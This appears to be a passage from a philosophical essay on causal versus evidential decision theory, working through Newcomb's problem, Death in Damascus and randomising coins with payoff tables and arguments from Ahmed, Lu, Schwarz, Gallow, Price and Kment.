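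This may be why the man's argument is so tempting afterwards. Once he has tossed, he is nearly certain that the box would be empty if he tossed, which is easy to mistake for discovering that tossing empties it. Andy Egan proposed in 2007 that agents should evaluate each act using the causal opinions they would have after doing it. Fusco shows that, given the standard assumptions about conditionals, this proposal always agrees with EDT. Under the proposal, the toss would be worth 10,500 in the forecast version and taking one box would be worth 990,000. Egan would not have welcomed that result, because he thought CDT was right about Newcomb's problem.

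### Filling the box with the same probability

Nozick's rule penalises any randomising equally, even if the agent is 99.9% likely to take one box. Aaronson's rule is gentler, because it matches the chance of a full box to p, the agent's own probability of taking one box. In Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a student asks why one can't escape the paradox by flipping a coin, and Aaronson replies with the expected payoff:

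1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

The three terms on the left are for taking only the opaque box when it is full, taking both boxes when the opaque one is full, and taking both when it is empty. The fourth possibility, taking only the opaque box when it is empty, pays nothing. The table compares the rules for a predictor who always foresees the weights.

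| Probability of taking one box | V under Nozick's rule | V under Aaronson's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 900,100 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500,500 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under Aaronson's rule, an evidential reasoner loses $9,990 for each percentage point he lowers p by, so EDT recommends p = 1. Aaronson concludes from the formula that randomness doesn't change the nature of the paradox. When a reader of his blog objected that a coin would stop the predictor from being 100% accurate, he replied that the predictor doesn't need to be, as long as she can make the payoff depend on p in this way.

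But maximising this formula treats the chance of a full box as something that changes with p, whereas CDT holds it fixed. If the man expects it to be r,

U(p) = 1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − p)

He now gains $10 for each percentage point he lowers p, so CDT recommends p = 0. If he is certain he will toss a fair coin, r is one half and the toss is worth $500,500, but taking both boxes would be worth $501,000.

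Another reader, Boaz, suggested thinking of the choice as picking a randomised circuit and handing it to the predictor, and Aaronson agreed. But then the man chooses p before she fills the box, as he did with the card, and CDT would also recommend p = 1. Aaronson has a reason to treat the two situations alike, since he thinks a good enough predictor must simulate the agent, who can't tell whether he is the simulation. If she makes her forecast some other way, his formula gives V but not U.

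### The case for backtracking

Some philosophers think an agent should use backtracking conditionals when he decides. Harper attributes the suggestion to Horgan's *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981). On this reading, the probability that the box would be empty if the man tossed is 0.99 from the start, and the calculations give the same results as EDT.

Backtracking is at least a normal way to use English. *Backtracking Counterfactuals Revisited* (Khoo 2018) defends a theory in which context helps determine which historical possibilities a conditional covers, so premise 2 may be true in the right context. Horgan is also among the philosophers who recommend taking one box. Those who backtrack can argue that if the predictor is certain to be right, the mismatched outcomes will never occur, so the only choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

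John Martin Fischer argued that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and still rely on the fact that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replies that this argument, though ingenious, fails. A two-boxer's position is easier to defend if he accepts premise 2 as a claim about what his toss indicates and leaves it out of the calculation of U.

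Harper objects more directly that calculating with backtracking conditionals conflicts with ordinary game theory. In the game below, each cell gives the agent's payoff first and the opponent's second.

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Up | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| Agent plays Down | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

The agent is certain that his opponent will make the best reply to whatever he does, playing Left against Up and Right against Down. V is therefore 3 for Up and 2 for Down, so an agent who maximises V chooses Up. An agent who backtracks also chooses Up, because he reasons that if he played Up, she would have played Left. But Down gives him a higher payoff whichever move she makes, and the game-theoretic solution is Down and Right. In games of this kind, by assumption, neither player's move affects the other's, so each chance hypothesis about her move gives Left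 the same chance whether he plays Up or Down. To cross out the mismatched cells (Up with Right and Down with Left), he would have to know that playing Up would make her certain to play Left. Being sure that the cells won't occur is not enough, and Harper rejects the argument about a perfect predictor for the same reason.

Harper allows some backtracking. The agent needs it to work out what his opponent is probably doing if he is playing Up. He should then hold her move fixed and ask how Down would have done against it, which gives 10 instead of 3. Similarly, the man with the coin may infer from his toss that the opaque box is almost certainly empty. If it is, the toss is worth $500 on average, taking both boxes $1,000 and taking one nothing.

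A one-boxer need not see the game as an objection to his view, since agents who play Up against such an opponent get 3 and those who play Down get 2. He can accept that result and reject the standard solution. But he then gives the same advice whether the opponent moves independently or waits to see the agent's move. CDT recommends Down in the first case and Up in the second, where playing Up would cause her to play Left.

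## A coin the predictor cannot foresee

Arif Ahmed published the story of the merchant in "Dicing with Death" (2014), and he thinks it refutes CDT. The man in Damascus can go to Aleppo, stay where he is, or pay the merchant a small fee, d, and let a fair coin decide. Heads sends him to Aleppo and tails keeps him in Damascus. Death has already written down a city, and he can foresee the man's choices but not how the coin lands. Lu doubts that Death could foresee the choices without foreseeing the coin, but the argument can assume that he could.

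Ahmed's table, as Lu reproduces it, has three acts and four states. Survival is again worth 10 and death 0, and the man pays the fee whether he lives or dies.

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | −d | 10 − d | 10 − d | −d |

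### Why CDT rejects the coin

Write e for the man's credence that Death wrote down Damascus. Going to Aleppo saves him if Death did so, and staying saves him if Death did not. The coin gives him an even chance wherever Death is, so it is worth 5 − d in both cases:

U(Aleppo) = 10 × e

U(Damascus) = 10 × (1 − e)

U(coin) = (1 − e) × (5 − d) + e × (5 − d) = 5 − d

The values of the two cities always add up to 10, so they cannot both be below 5. If the coin beats Damascus, then Damascus is worth less than 5 − d. Aleppo is therefore worth more than 5 + d, so the coin loses to Aleppo. The calculations for a fee of 0.1 are as follows.

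| Credence that Death is in Damascus | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | U(coin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 4.9 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 4.9 |

The coin comes closest to matching the better city when the man thinks Death is equally likely to be in either one, and even then it is worth less by the full fee. He can therefore refuse the coin without an opinion about where Death is, though he needs one to choose between the cities. Soares and Levinstein make the same calculation in dollars. If the man's life is worth $1,000, travel is free and the coin costs $1, the coin is worth $499 and the better city is worth at least $500.

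If the man refuses the coin, there may never be a toss, so one might object to the columns for heads and tails. Lu answers that the merchant can toss it anyway, and proves that splitting every state by a fact that makes no difference to the outcomes leaves U unchanged. One could also leave the toss out of the states, because Lewis's dependency hypotheses can include chances. Two columns are then enough, one for each city Death may have written down, and the entry for the coin is 5 − d in both.

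EDT also values the coin at 5 − d. The two theories disagree about the cities. If Death is right about direct choices with probability r, then

V(Aleppo) = V(Damascus) = 10 × (1 − r)

At 99% accuracy each city is worth 0.1, so EDT recommends the coin at any fee below 4.9, which is nearly half the value of the man's life. The theories can disagree even when the predictor is much less accurate. At a fee of 0.1, the coin has the higher V if Death is right more than 51% of the time.

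### From the sums to an argument

Lu sets out the argument that Ahmed builds on this result as three premises:

1. CDT does not recommend buying the coin.
2. Buying the coin is the uniquely rational thing to do.
3. A theory that fails to recommend the uniquely rational act here cannot be the correct theory.

If all three are true, CDT is false. Lu accepts premise 1. Soares and Levinstein are slightly more cautious, because they aim the case at the versions of CDT that Joyce and Frank Arntzenius defend and do not rule out that another version would buy the coin. It is hard to see how such a version would work, since no single credence about where Death is makes both cities worth less than 5. A theory that compares expected utilities would therefore have to judge Aleppo by one credence and Damascus by another, perhaps those the man would have after choosing each. Egan proposed using those credences,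 and Fusco showed that his proposal agrees with EDT. Otherwise, the theory would need some rule besides maximising U.

Premise 3 is close to a truism, so the argument depends mostly on premise 2. The evidence for premise 2 is how many people survive with and without the coin. Suppose 1,000 people refuse the coin and 1,000 buy it. If Death is right about 99% of those who refuse, about 10 of them live. Of those who buy, about 500 live, each a dollar poorer. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even a committed defender of CDT would really refuse to pay a dollar for the coin.

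The premise also assumes that the man cannot get the same protection for free, because, as Lu points out, nobody should pay for a random choice he can make at home with a penny. In Ahmed's story the man has no free alternative, since Death can foresee any choice he makes without the merchant.

### Two goalkeepers

Lu admits that refusing the coin is highly counterintuitive, but thinks the intuition belongs to a different case. Imagine a footballer about to take a penalty against a goalkeeper who has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced. The goalkeeper predicts whether the ball will go left or right by watching the kicker's face and small muscle movements. The kicker's coach has given him a gadget. Pressing its button gives him an electric shock that immediately randomises the direction of his kick, without affecting its power or precision, and leaves a small scar on his hand.

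The kicker should press the button at the moment he strikes the ball. The goalkeeper has not yet made his prediction, and the shock makes the movements he is watching useless to him. This loss of information causes the chance of a goal to rise from 1% to 50%, so CDT recommends using the gadget, as EDT does.

Lu then changes the case so that the goalkeeper is just as successful, but so confident that he picks a side as soon as the kicker steps onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. The gadget cannot take any information away from him, because he has stopped looking. Lu hopes that most readers will agree that the kicker should not press the button now, since pressing it could only leave him with a scar. Death is like the goalkeeper with his eyes shut, because the appointment was in Death's book before he met the man. On this account, if people want to buy the coin, it is because they picture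 Death as still watching.

Let a goal be worth 10 and the scar cost d. The values are then as follows.

| | Kicking without the gadget | Using the gadget |
|---|---|---|
| U, eyes open | 0.1 | 5 − d |
| V, eyes open | 0.1 | 5 − d |
| U, eyes shut | At least 5 for the better side | 5 − d |
| V, eyes shut | 0.1 | 5 − d |

An evidentialist will answer that the goalkeeper's record is reason enough to use the gadget, whether or not his eyes are open. Out of 100 kickers who ignore the gadget, one scores. Out of 100 who use it, about 50 score, and that improvement is worth a scar. A reader who finds it silly to press the button may not have taken the record seriously. A goalkeeper who dives with his eyes shut should save about half the penalties that are on target, and if this one did, an evidentialist would also advise against the scar.

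The goalkeeper's record implies that he can also foresee a last-moment change of plan. If he only read the plan the kicker had when stepping onto the pitch, the kicker could apparently beat him by switching sides at the last moment, without any gadget. But then the goalkeeper would not save 99% of penalties against people who know about this habit. Since he must foresee the switch too, switching is no better than keeping to the plan.

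Lu anticipates the complaint that no goalkeeper could do this, and replies that the same complaint applies to Death. The reply is fair, but it helps the evidentialist as much as it helps CDT. If a reader finds both predictors unbelievable, their intuitions about either are unreliable, including any intuition against the gadget.

Lu's diagnosis also does not fit everyone who wants to buy the coin. Soares and Levinstein state that the coin has no effect on where Death is and that Death cannot revise his prediction, and they still think it clear that one should pay, so they cannot be relying on an unnoticed assumption that the prediction is still open. The example of the two goalkeepers does show that randomising is more attractive when it hides something from a predictor who is still looking, and some of the coin's appeal may come from such cases.

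### Paying with one's arms

Raising the merchant's fee is another way to test the intuition. In a 2017 blog post, also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz imagines that the fee is the man's arms. Under EDT, he should still buy the coin if survival without arms is valuable enough. If losing his arms subtracts 4 on the scale where survival is worth 10, the coin is worth 5 − 4 = 1 and each city is worth 0.1.

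Suppose the man is fairly certain that he will accept the deal. He should then think that Death foresaw a toss and chose a city without knowing where the coin would send him. He has no reason to think Death is in Aleppo rather than Damascus. If he just walked to Aleppo, it seems, he would have an even chance of living and would keep his arms. U is 5 for Aleppo and 1 for the coin. Schwarz finds it intuitive that he should have doubts about going through with the deal.

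The evidentialist will point to what happens to people who act on these doubts. A man who keeps his arms and walks to Aleppo has chosen Aleppo without the coin, and Death predicts such choices with 99% reliability. The man was wrong about himself when he was confident that he would give up his arms for the coin, and Death probably did not make the same mistake. About 99 of every 100 people who turn away from the merchant at the last moment die, compared with about 50 of every 100 who go through with the trade.

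A patient with gangrene might reasonably give up a limb for an even chance of survival if he would almost certainly die otherwise. CDT also recommends the amputation, because removing the infected limb would itself improve his chances. The merchant's bargain has the same survival rates, but a follower of CDT would see the man as giving up his arms for an even chance that he already has.

Many people may want to buy the coin for a penny but refuse it if they would have to give up their arms. Neither theory gives that pair of answers for the reasons people are likely to have. CDT rejects both offers, and with these figures EDT accepts both. But the pattern makes sense for someone who is unsure which theory is right. Suppose he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. At a fee of 0.1, he loses 0.1 by buying the coin if CDT is correct, and 4.8 by refusing it if EDT is correct. At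 a fee of 4, he loses 4 by buying it if CDT is correct, and 0.9 by refusing it if EDT is correct. If he can compare the two theories' losses on one scale, which is open to dispute, he has a reason to buy the coin for a penny but not to give up his arms for it. Reluctance to accept the larger fee is therefore weak evidence for CDT.

Schwarz's further reply to premise 2 does not depend on the size of the fee. People may settle on the coin by elimination. Going straight to Aleppo and staying in Damascus both look irrational, so they conclude that the coin must be the rational choice. But this assumes that one of the three is rational, and perhaps none is. Schwarz concedes that the verdict that none is would be "a little awkward". He also compares the four cases given by whether Death can foresee the coin and whether Death can foresee the man's own tie-break. He finds that EDT seems to do better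 than CDT only in Ahmed's case.

The reply works against someone who argues for the coin only by ruling out the cities. The survivor count is a separate, more direct argument for the coin, and it would still hold if no option met every standard of rational choice. If one option gives an even chance of life and the others almost none, the fact that it too has a flaw is a weak objection to it.

### A prediction already made

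CDT gives no credit to the coin because of how it evaluates the cities. Soares and Levinstein explain this with a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They draw a diagram in which the man's predisposition influences both what he does and what Death writes down. To calculate U for going to Aleppo, CDT sets the act to "Aleppo" from outside, as if a stranger had tied the man to a horse, and leaves the probability that Death is there unchanged.

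Using the coin causes the man's destination to depend on the toss instead of on his predisposition, which is what Death had studied. But in the calculation of U, going directly to Aleppo is already independent of his predisposition, because CDT treats the act as set from outside. The man therefore gains nothing further by buying the merchant's coin. The gadget was valuable against the watchful goalkeeper because it stopped information from reaching him before he dived, but the coin cannot keep any information from Death, who made his prediction long ago.

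Soares and Levinstein consider this a fault in CDT. They say that if the man had refused the coin and gone to Aleppo, Death would have met him there. They regard that link as more than a coincidence, because Death based his entry on how the man makes decisions, and the coin lets the man escape the link even after Death has made the entry. A follower of CDT can accept their backtracking conditional without basing his decision on it.

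Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In their example, Carl, who follows CDT, can buy a truly random coin for $1. He can predict that he will die if he goes to either city directly, and that he has a 50% chance of surviving if he uses the coin. Yet when he calculates what each act would cause, he concludes that the coin isn't worth $1. Yudkowsky and Soares take this mismatch between Carl's predictions and his calculations as a reason to doubt CDT.

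Two-boxers already face a mismatch of this kind in Newcomb's problem, so if the mismatch refutes CDT, Newcomb's problem had already refuted it. The coin strengthens the case against CDT only if CDT's defenders find it harder to explain away than the empty box.

It is harder in one respect. Two-boxers can say that one-boxers had better options, and Lu extends this defence to Damascus. On Lu's account, the man's options are bad, and CDT cannot be blamed for failing to improve them. But everyone who meets Death in Damascus has the same options: a city where he would live, a city where he would die, and a coin that would send him to either with equal probability. The people who buy the coin therefore do better without having had better options.

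Lu also compares Death to a demon who punishes anyone for deliberating as a follower of CDT, since a theory is surely not false because a demon dislikes it. The comparison would be apt if Death killed such people whatever they did. But in Ahmed's story, a follower of CDT who buys the coin against his theory's advice has the same even chance of surviving as anyone else who buys it, because Death kills him only if he goes to the city that Death foresaw.

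What each man can say afterwards also matters. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can point out that he would have left with nothing if he had taken only that box. A man who refuses the coin and meets Death in Aleppo cannot defend his choice this way. If Death's appointment is held fixed, as CDT requires, he would have been safe in Damascus and the coin would have given him an even chance of being there, so he chose the worst of his three options.

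A defender of CDT can reply that staying in Damascus would have been better still. In every column of Ahmed's table the best act is to go directly to one of the cities, so a friend who had read the appointment book would never advise buying the coin. But the man has not read the book, and someone who lacks information may reasonably choose an act that he knows is not the best. A doctor who cannot tell which of two diseases a patient has may prescribe a drug that partly relieves either, if the cure for one disease would kill a patient with the other. CDT itself would recommend such a drug if partial relief were worth enough. It rejects the coin only because, by its calculation, the man has an even chance without it.

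The survivor count alone is not sufficient, because some statistics of this kind are useless for deciding what to do. Soares and Levinstein, who reject EDT as well as CDT, give the example of a woman who has heard a rumour that her house has termites. An infestation would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the house is infested, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if one of two things is true: either the house is clean and she will pay on receiving the letter, or it is infested and she will not. Recipients who pay nearly always have clean houses, and recipients who refuse nearly always have termites. EDT therefore tells her to pay, although paying has no effect on whether her house is infested.

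If evidentialists defended buying the coin only by comparing people who have paid with people who have not, they would also have to defend paying when the letter arrives. But the two cases differ when we count everybody. People who would pay on receiving the letter have infested houses just as often as other people do. The only difference is that they receive the letter when their houses are clean, and lose $1,000 each time. By contrast, among all those who meet Death and the merchant, people who would buy the coin survive more often than people who would refuse it. A critic of CDT can therefore recommend the coin without accepting that every correlation between an act and a good outcome is a reason to do the act. The critic must then explain which correlations do count, and a follower of CDT will say that, of the available accounts, only the causal one avoids making the man responsible for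 an entry he had no power to change.

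## A coin the predictor can foresee

The coin that Ahmed's merchant sells is worth buying only because Death cannot predict how it will land. Suppose instead that a neighbour gives the man in Damascus a sealed envelope. Weeks ago she tossed a fair coin, wrote the result on a card and sealed the card inside. The man can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus, or open the envelope and let the card decide, going to Aleppo on heads and staying in Damascus on tails. The envelope is free, and he has no idea which result is on the card. But Death read the card before he wrote in the appointment book, and he also foresaw whether the man would use it. A number generator would work equally well as an example if Death knew its program and seed, so "tossing the coin" will mean using either device.

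Treat Death as practically certain to be right. V is then 0 for all three acts, and EDT is indifferent between them.

### What the coin is worth under CDT

The man's act credences in going to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and tossing the coin are a, d and c, which add up to 1. He thinks the card is equally likely to say heads or tails, whichever of the three he is going to do. Survival is worth 10, as before.

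| | Book says Aleppo, card says heads | Book says Aleppo, card says tails | Book says Damascus, card says heads | Book says Damascus, card says tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss the coin | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| His credence | (a + c)/2 | a/2 | d/2 | (d + c)/2 |

The payoffs are those of Ahmed's table without the fee. The bottom row differs because the book and the card are now correlated. The book can name Aleppo while the card shows heads in two ways. The man may be about to go straight to Aleppo with a card that happens to show heads (probability a/2), or he may be about to toss and let the card send him there (probability c/2). But if the book names Aleppo and the card shows tails, he must be about to go straight to Aleppo, since Death would have written "Damascus" if he were going to obey the card. The same reasoning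 gives the two credences for Damascus.

Multiplying each payoff by its credence and adding up gives

U(Aleppo) = 10 × (d + c/2)

U(Damascus) = 10 × (a + c/2)

U(coin) = 10 × (a/2 + d/2) = 5 × (1 − c)

If he thinks the two cities equally likely, so that a = d, the values are as follows.

| Credence in tossing | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | U(coin) | V of every act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
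| 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row the man is sure that he won't toss. Death's entry then reflects the man's direct choice of city and is independent of the card, so if he tossed after all, with the entry and the card unchanged, he would have an even chance of living. If 100 men ride straight to Aleppo, meet Death there and leave their envelopes unopened, about 50 of the envelopes will say tails. CDT implies that the men with those envelopes would have lived if they had opened them. In the bottom row the man is sure that he will toss, so he is also sure that the book already names the city on the card.

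In general, his credence that the book and the card name the same city is c + (1 − c)/2. CDT therefore counts the match between the coin and the prediction only to the extent that he already expects to toss. EDT counts it in full, because it evaluates the toss on the supposition that he makes it. An evidential reasoner will point out that nobody who opens an envelope lives, so the 50 men "would have lived" only if we hold each man's entry fixed, and Death would have made a different entry for a man who opened his envelope.

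CDT never positively recommends this coin, because the coin is worth at most 5 and the better city is worth at least 5. The theories give different advice only if something else makes the coin attractive. Suppose the man must pay 1 if he chooses a city himself, and thinks the cities equally likely. EDT then recommends the coin, since he will die anyway and can avoid the charge. Under CDT each city is worth 4, so the coin is better only while c is below 0.2. The advice to toss gets worse as he becomes more confident that he will follow it, and even the free coin would leave him without a ratifiable act.

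Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* compares the theories by how well their followers would do on average. When Death can foresee both the coin and the man's tie-break, everyone scores 0. When Death can foresee the coin but not the tie-break, a follower of CDT who remains undecided scores 5, while EDT allows the man to decide on Aleppo and die. The comparison is slightly unfair to EDT, because if the man knows that Death can't foresee his whims, and he can choose to act on one, then doing so has a V of 5 and EDT recommends it.

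### Why the card belongs in the dependency hypotheses

It is tempting to use only two states, one for each city Death may have written down, and to give the coin an even chance of saving the man in both. That was correct for the merchant's coin. Here it gives

U(coin) = (a + c/2) × 5 + (d + c/2) × 5 = 5

whatever c is. A man who was certain to toss, and therefore certain to die, would still value the toss at 5. The result conflicts with the rule that U and V are equal for an act the agent is certain he will do.

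One might try to correct the two entries for the coin by using the man's chance of living given that he tosses and given what Death has written in the book. Both chances are 0. If the man tosses, Death would have written "Aleppo" only if the card showed heads, and the same reasoning applies to Damascus. With these entries the coin is worth 0 for any c, and the calculation is simply V. The table shows what each method gives when a = d.

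| How the coin's value is calculated | c = 0 | c = 1/2 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, even chance in each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two states, chance of living given the toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four states, with the card included | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Both two-state methods need an extra probability, because "the book says Aleppo" does not settle what would happen if the man tossed. Setting that probability at one half ignores what he knows about Death, while letting it depend on the toss brings back the kind of evidence that Lewis designed U to exclude. Adding the card makes the extra probability unnecessary. For example, if the book says Aleppo and the card says tails, then tossing would save him.

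A complete dependency hypothesis has to include the card in any case, because its message affects what tossing would do. The card also meets the condition that the act must not affect it. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, turns this condition into a general constraint on causal decision theory: anything causally independent of your choice would have been the same if you had chosen differently. The message on the neighbour's card would be the same whether or not the man opened the envelope, and so would a seeded number generator's next output, provided that its timing does not depend on him.

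An ordinary coin needs more care, since there may be no throw unless the man makes one. If physics determines how the coin would land were he to throw it now, that conditional fact can play the role of the card. The man's throwing the coin could not have changed anything Death knew when he predicted the throw.

### A chancy result that someone foresees

In a variant of the case, the man has a quantum coin instead of the card, and nobody tosses it unless he chooses to. Death could reliably predict the outcome only by some strange means. Gallow uses "foreknowledge" to mean knowledge caused by the future events it is about, such as a time traveller might have.

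If Death has foreknowledge in this sense, the problem may disappear. Suppose he sees in a crystal ball where the man ends up and copies the name of the city into his book. The man's act then helps to cause the entry, even though the entry comes first. CDT and EDT both value every act at 0, for the same reason that they agreed about a predictor who reads the agent's card through frosted glass. The two theories can differ only if the entry reliably matches the coin although neither the act nor the result of the toss influences it.

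Lewis's use of chances then gives a strange answer. If the dependency hypothesis specifies only that the coin would have an even chance of landing heads, and the calculation uses that chance, the toss is worth 5 no matter how sure the man is that he will toss the coin. This is the same mistake as with the sealed card, except that the chances here are real.

Lewis held that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally have a credence equal to that chance, but he made an exception for people with information from the future. Someone who knows that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses should not have a credence of one half in heads on one of those tosses. But when he presented his decision theory, he set aside cases in which the agent has foreknowledge of chance processes, and called them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

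### Price's bets against Lewis

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that Lewis could not set these cases aside so easily. In one of his examples, God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet pays $100 on heads and $50 on tails. Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. Then Satan, who can see the future and tells the truth, adds that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when you bet. On other occasions it lands tails about half the time. With these figures, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50.

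If you have to bet, Lewis's exception seems to imply that your credence in tails should be 0.99 and that you should bet on tails. Price then changes the case so that you can decline the bet. Satan's information now concerns only what happens if you bet, and you have to calculate U from unconditional credences. According to Price, the only ones available are one half for each side, so under CDT you should bet on heads. It would be odd for the right to refuse a free bet to change which bet you should make. But if Lewis recommends heads in both versions, he ignores Satan's evidence when you have to bet, although his view of chance requires him to use it there. If he recommends tails in both, he seems to abandon CDT.

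The argument overlooks act credences. Write b for your credence that you will bet, and let the two states be that the coin lands heads and that it lands tails. Your unconditional credence in tails is then

P(tails) = 0.99 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b)

and tails is the better bet once b is above about 0.34. Since declining is worth nothing and both bets are worth something, you can be confident that you will bet. CDT then recommends tails in both versions, and the option of declining makes no practical difference. Price is sympathetic to the view that people who are deliberating have no credences about their own acts, and might reject the calculation for that reason. But without act credences it is hard to see where his figure of one half comes from, since it is the credence of someone who is sure not to bet.

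This reply works only if the coin's result is one of the states. Price also examines Lewis's formulation, in which the relevant hypothesis is only that the coin is fair. The value of each bet then depends on the probabilities used within that hypothesis. The chances favour betting on heads, while Satan's figures favour betting on tails, and Lewis's writings give some support to using either. The example succeeds as an objection to that formulation.

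Price has another version that act credences cannot resolve. A closed box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if heads. You may also take $1,000 from an open box. Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99% of the people who take only the closed box, and heads for 99% of those who take both. EDT therefore recommends taking only the closed box, as in Newcomb's problem. CDT recommends taking both, because taking the extra $1,000 does not affect how the coin lands.

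Price's remedy starts from the philosopher Ned Hall's proposal to treat chance as an expert on how much any piece of evidence matters. On Hall's view, if Satan's report is good evidence about the coin, then the chance of tails, given that report and your taking one box, is already high. Price extends the idea to causation, holding that an outcome depends causally on an act if and only if an expert advising the agent would treat the act as making a difference to the outcome's probability. Taking one box then counts as bringing about tails, and tossing the foreseen coin counts as putting the matching city into Death's book. The toss would therefore be worth 0 under CDT as well as EDT.

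A familiar objection is that a gene might cause both a taste for smoking and cancer, and that not smoking would not remove the gene. Price agrees, but replies that a smoker who understands her own urges already has the evidence that her decision would otherwise provide, so an expert would not treat her decision as further evidence about her genes. That defends the definition in ordinary medical cases, but it does not persuade anyone to use it for Satan's coin. Price allows that one could keep the usual notion of causation there, but says it would still be rational to follow the evidence. This leaves the disagreement with two-boxers unresolved, because they can accept Satan's evidence about how the coin will land and still deny that taking one box would help it to land tails.

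### Gallow's defence of CDT

Gallow thinks that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT, but only if one stops inferring what an act would bring about directly from the chances. In an example he takes from Sidney Morgenbesser, you decline a bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. It seems certain that you would have won if you had taken the bet, although the chance of winning was only one half. Your bet would not have affected the coin, so it would still have landed heads.

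He applies this to a bet that costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. Someone will toss the coin whether or not you bet. A reliable oracle has told you that it will land tails. A calculation from the chances values the bet at

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25

and recommends it, although you know that you would lose. Jack Spencer, who raised the problem, concludes that the oracle's knowledge must have changed the chance. Gallow keeps the chance at one half and holds the result fixed, which makes the bet worth −$50. This is the same treatment that the sealed card received.

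The result cannot always stay fixed in this way, because sometimes the agent's choice helps to produce it. In another of Gallow's examples, you must flip either a black coin or a white one. The black coin lands heads two times in three and commits you to a bet, which wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin lands tails two times in three and involves no bet. The oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails. If you are in fact going to flip the black coin, flipping it would lose you $90. If you are going to flip the white one, the oracle's news was about the white coin. It gives you no information about how the black coin would have landed, and flipping the black coin would have been worth $30 on average. If b is now your credence in flipping the black coin,

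U(black) = −90 × b + 30 × (1 − b) = 30 − 120 × b

CDT therefore recommends the black coin if b is below one quarter and the white coin if it is above.

The quantum coin in Damascus can be treated in the same way. If the man is going to toss it, the toss would have the result that Death foresaw, and the man would die. If he is not, the coin would have had an even chance of saving him from whatever Death wrote. Its value is

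U(coin) = 0 × c + 5 × (1 − c) = 5 × (1 − c)

which is the value of the sealed card. The two calculations differ in what they say about men who don't toss. Each of those men has a card that definitely would or would not have saved him, whereas the quantum coin gives all of them the same even chance.

Many people will feel that flipping the black coin is a bad idea however b turns out, because the oracle has said tails. Gallow replies that you know the coin will land tails, but not that it will land tails whatever you do. He suggests imagining a friend in your position. If she flips the black coin, she loses $90 and would have done better with the white one. If she flips the white coin, she passes up a bet with good odds. Gallow thinks CDT is right about what each act would achieve, but he regards it as a fault that the theory's advice changes with the agent's expectations. He argues that this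 fault was already apparent in Death in Damascus, which doesn't involve foreknowledge.

An evidential reasoner can answer that everyone who acts on the good odds loses $90, since the oracle is always right about the coin that people do flip. The disagreement closely parallels the one about the unopened envelopes. Another of Gallow's cases is a stronger challenge to EDT. A pauper about to go into battle has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but the armour would cost his life savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. If life is worth 10 to him and his savings are worth 1, V is 10 for buying the armour and 11 for going without, so EDT recommends keeping his savings. CDT recommends buying the armour if his credence that he will buy it is above one fifth. In that case he may owe his survival to the armour, and it would be rash to rely on the prophecy instead.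 But paupers who hear the prophecy and keep their savings also survive, if the oracle is as good as he believes.

Christopher Hitchcock tries to give such news more weight by changing the order of the calculation. CDT first updates the agent's credences on everything he knows and then supposes the act. Hitchcock supposes the act first and then updates on what the agent has learned from the future. Gallow tests the proposal with two Christmas presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. You have a sticker, and the oracle says that the present you put it on will turn out to contain the toy. Hitchcock's method recommends putting the sticker on your own present. CDT is indifferent, since a sticker cannot turn coal into a toy. If your sister paid $90 to put the sticker on her present, someone who could see inside both presents would think she had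 wasted her money, whichever one contained the toy.

Hitchcock's order of calculation makes the toss worth 0 for any c when it is applied to the man in Damascus with the news that the book will prove right. It gets the evidential answer by using the news of a match to set aside the independence of the coin and the entry. Anyone who rejects the result of this method in the sticker case has the same reason to reject it here.

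### Kment's alternative

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also wants agents to hold fixed what their decisions do not affect, but he thinks CDT fails to do so consistently. In one of his examples, number 17 has just won a lottery. If you had bought ticket 17, the number would still have won, because your purchase has no influence on the draw. If the company had used a different but equally fair machine, 17 might not have won, because the choice of machine helped produce the result. Similarly, if the merchant tosses the quantum coin whatever the man chooses, it would have landed the same way had he chosen differently. If the man's choice starts the toss, it might not have.

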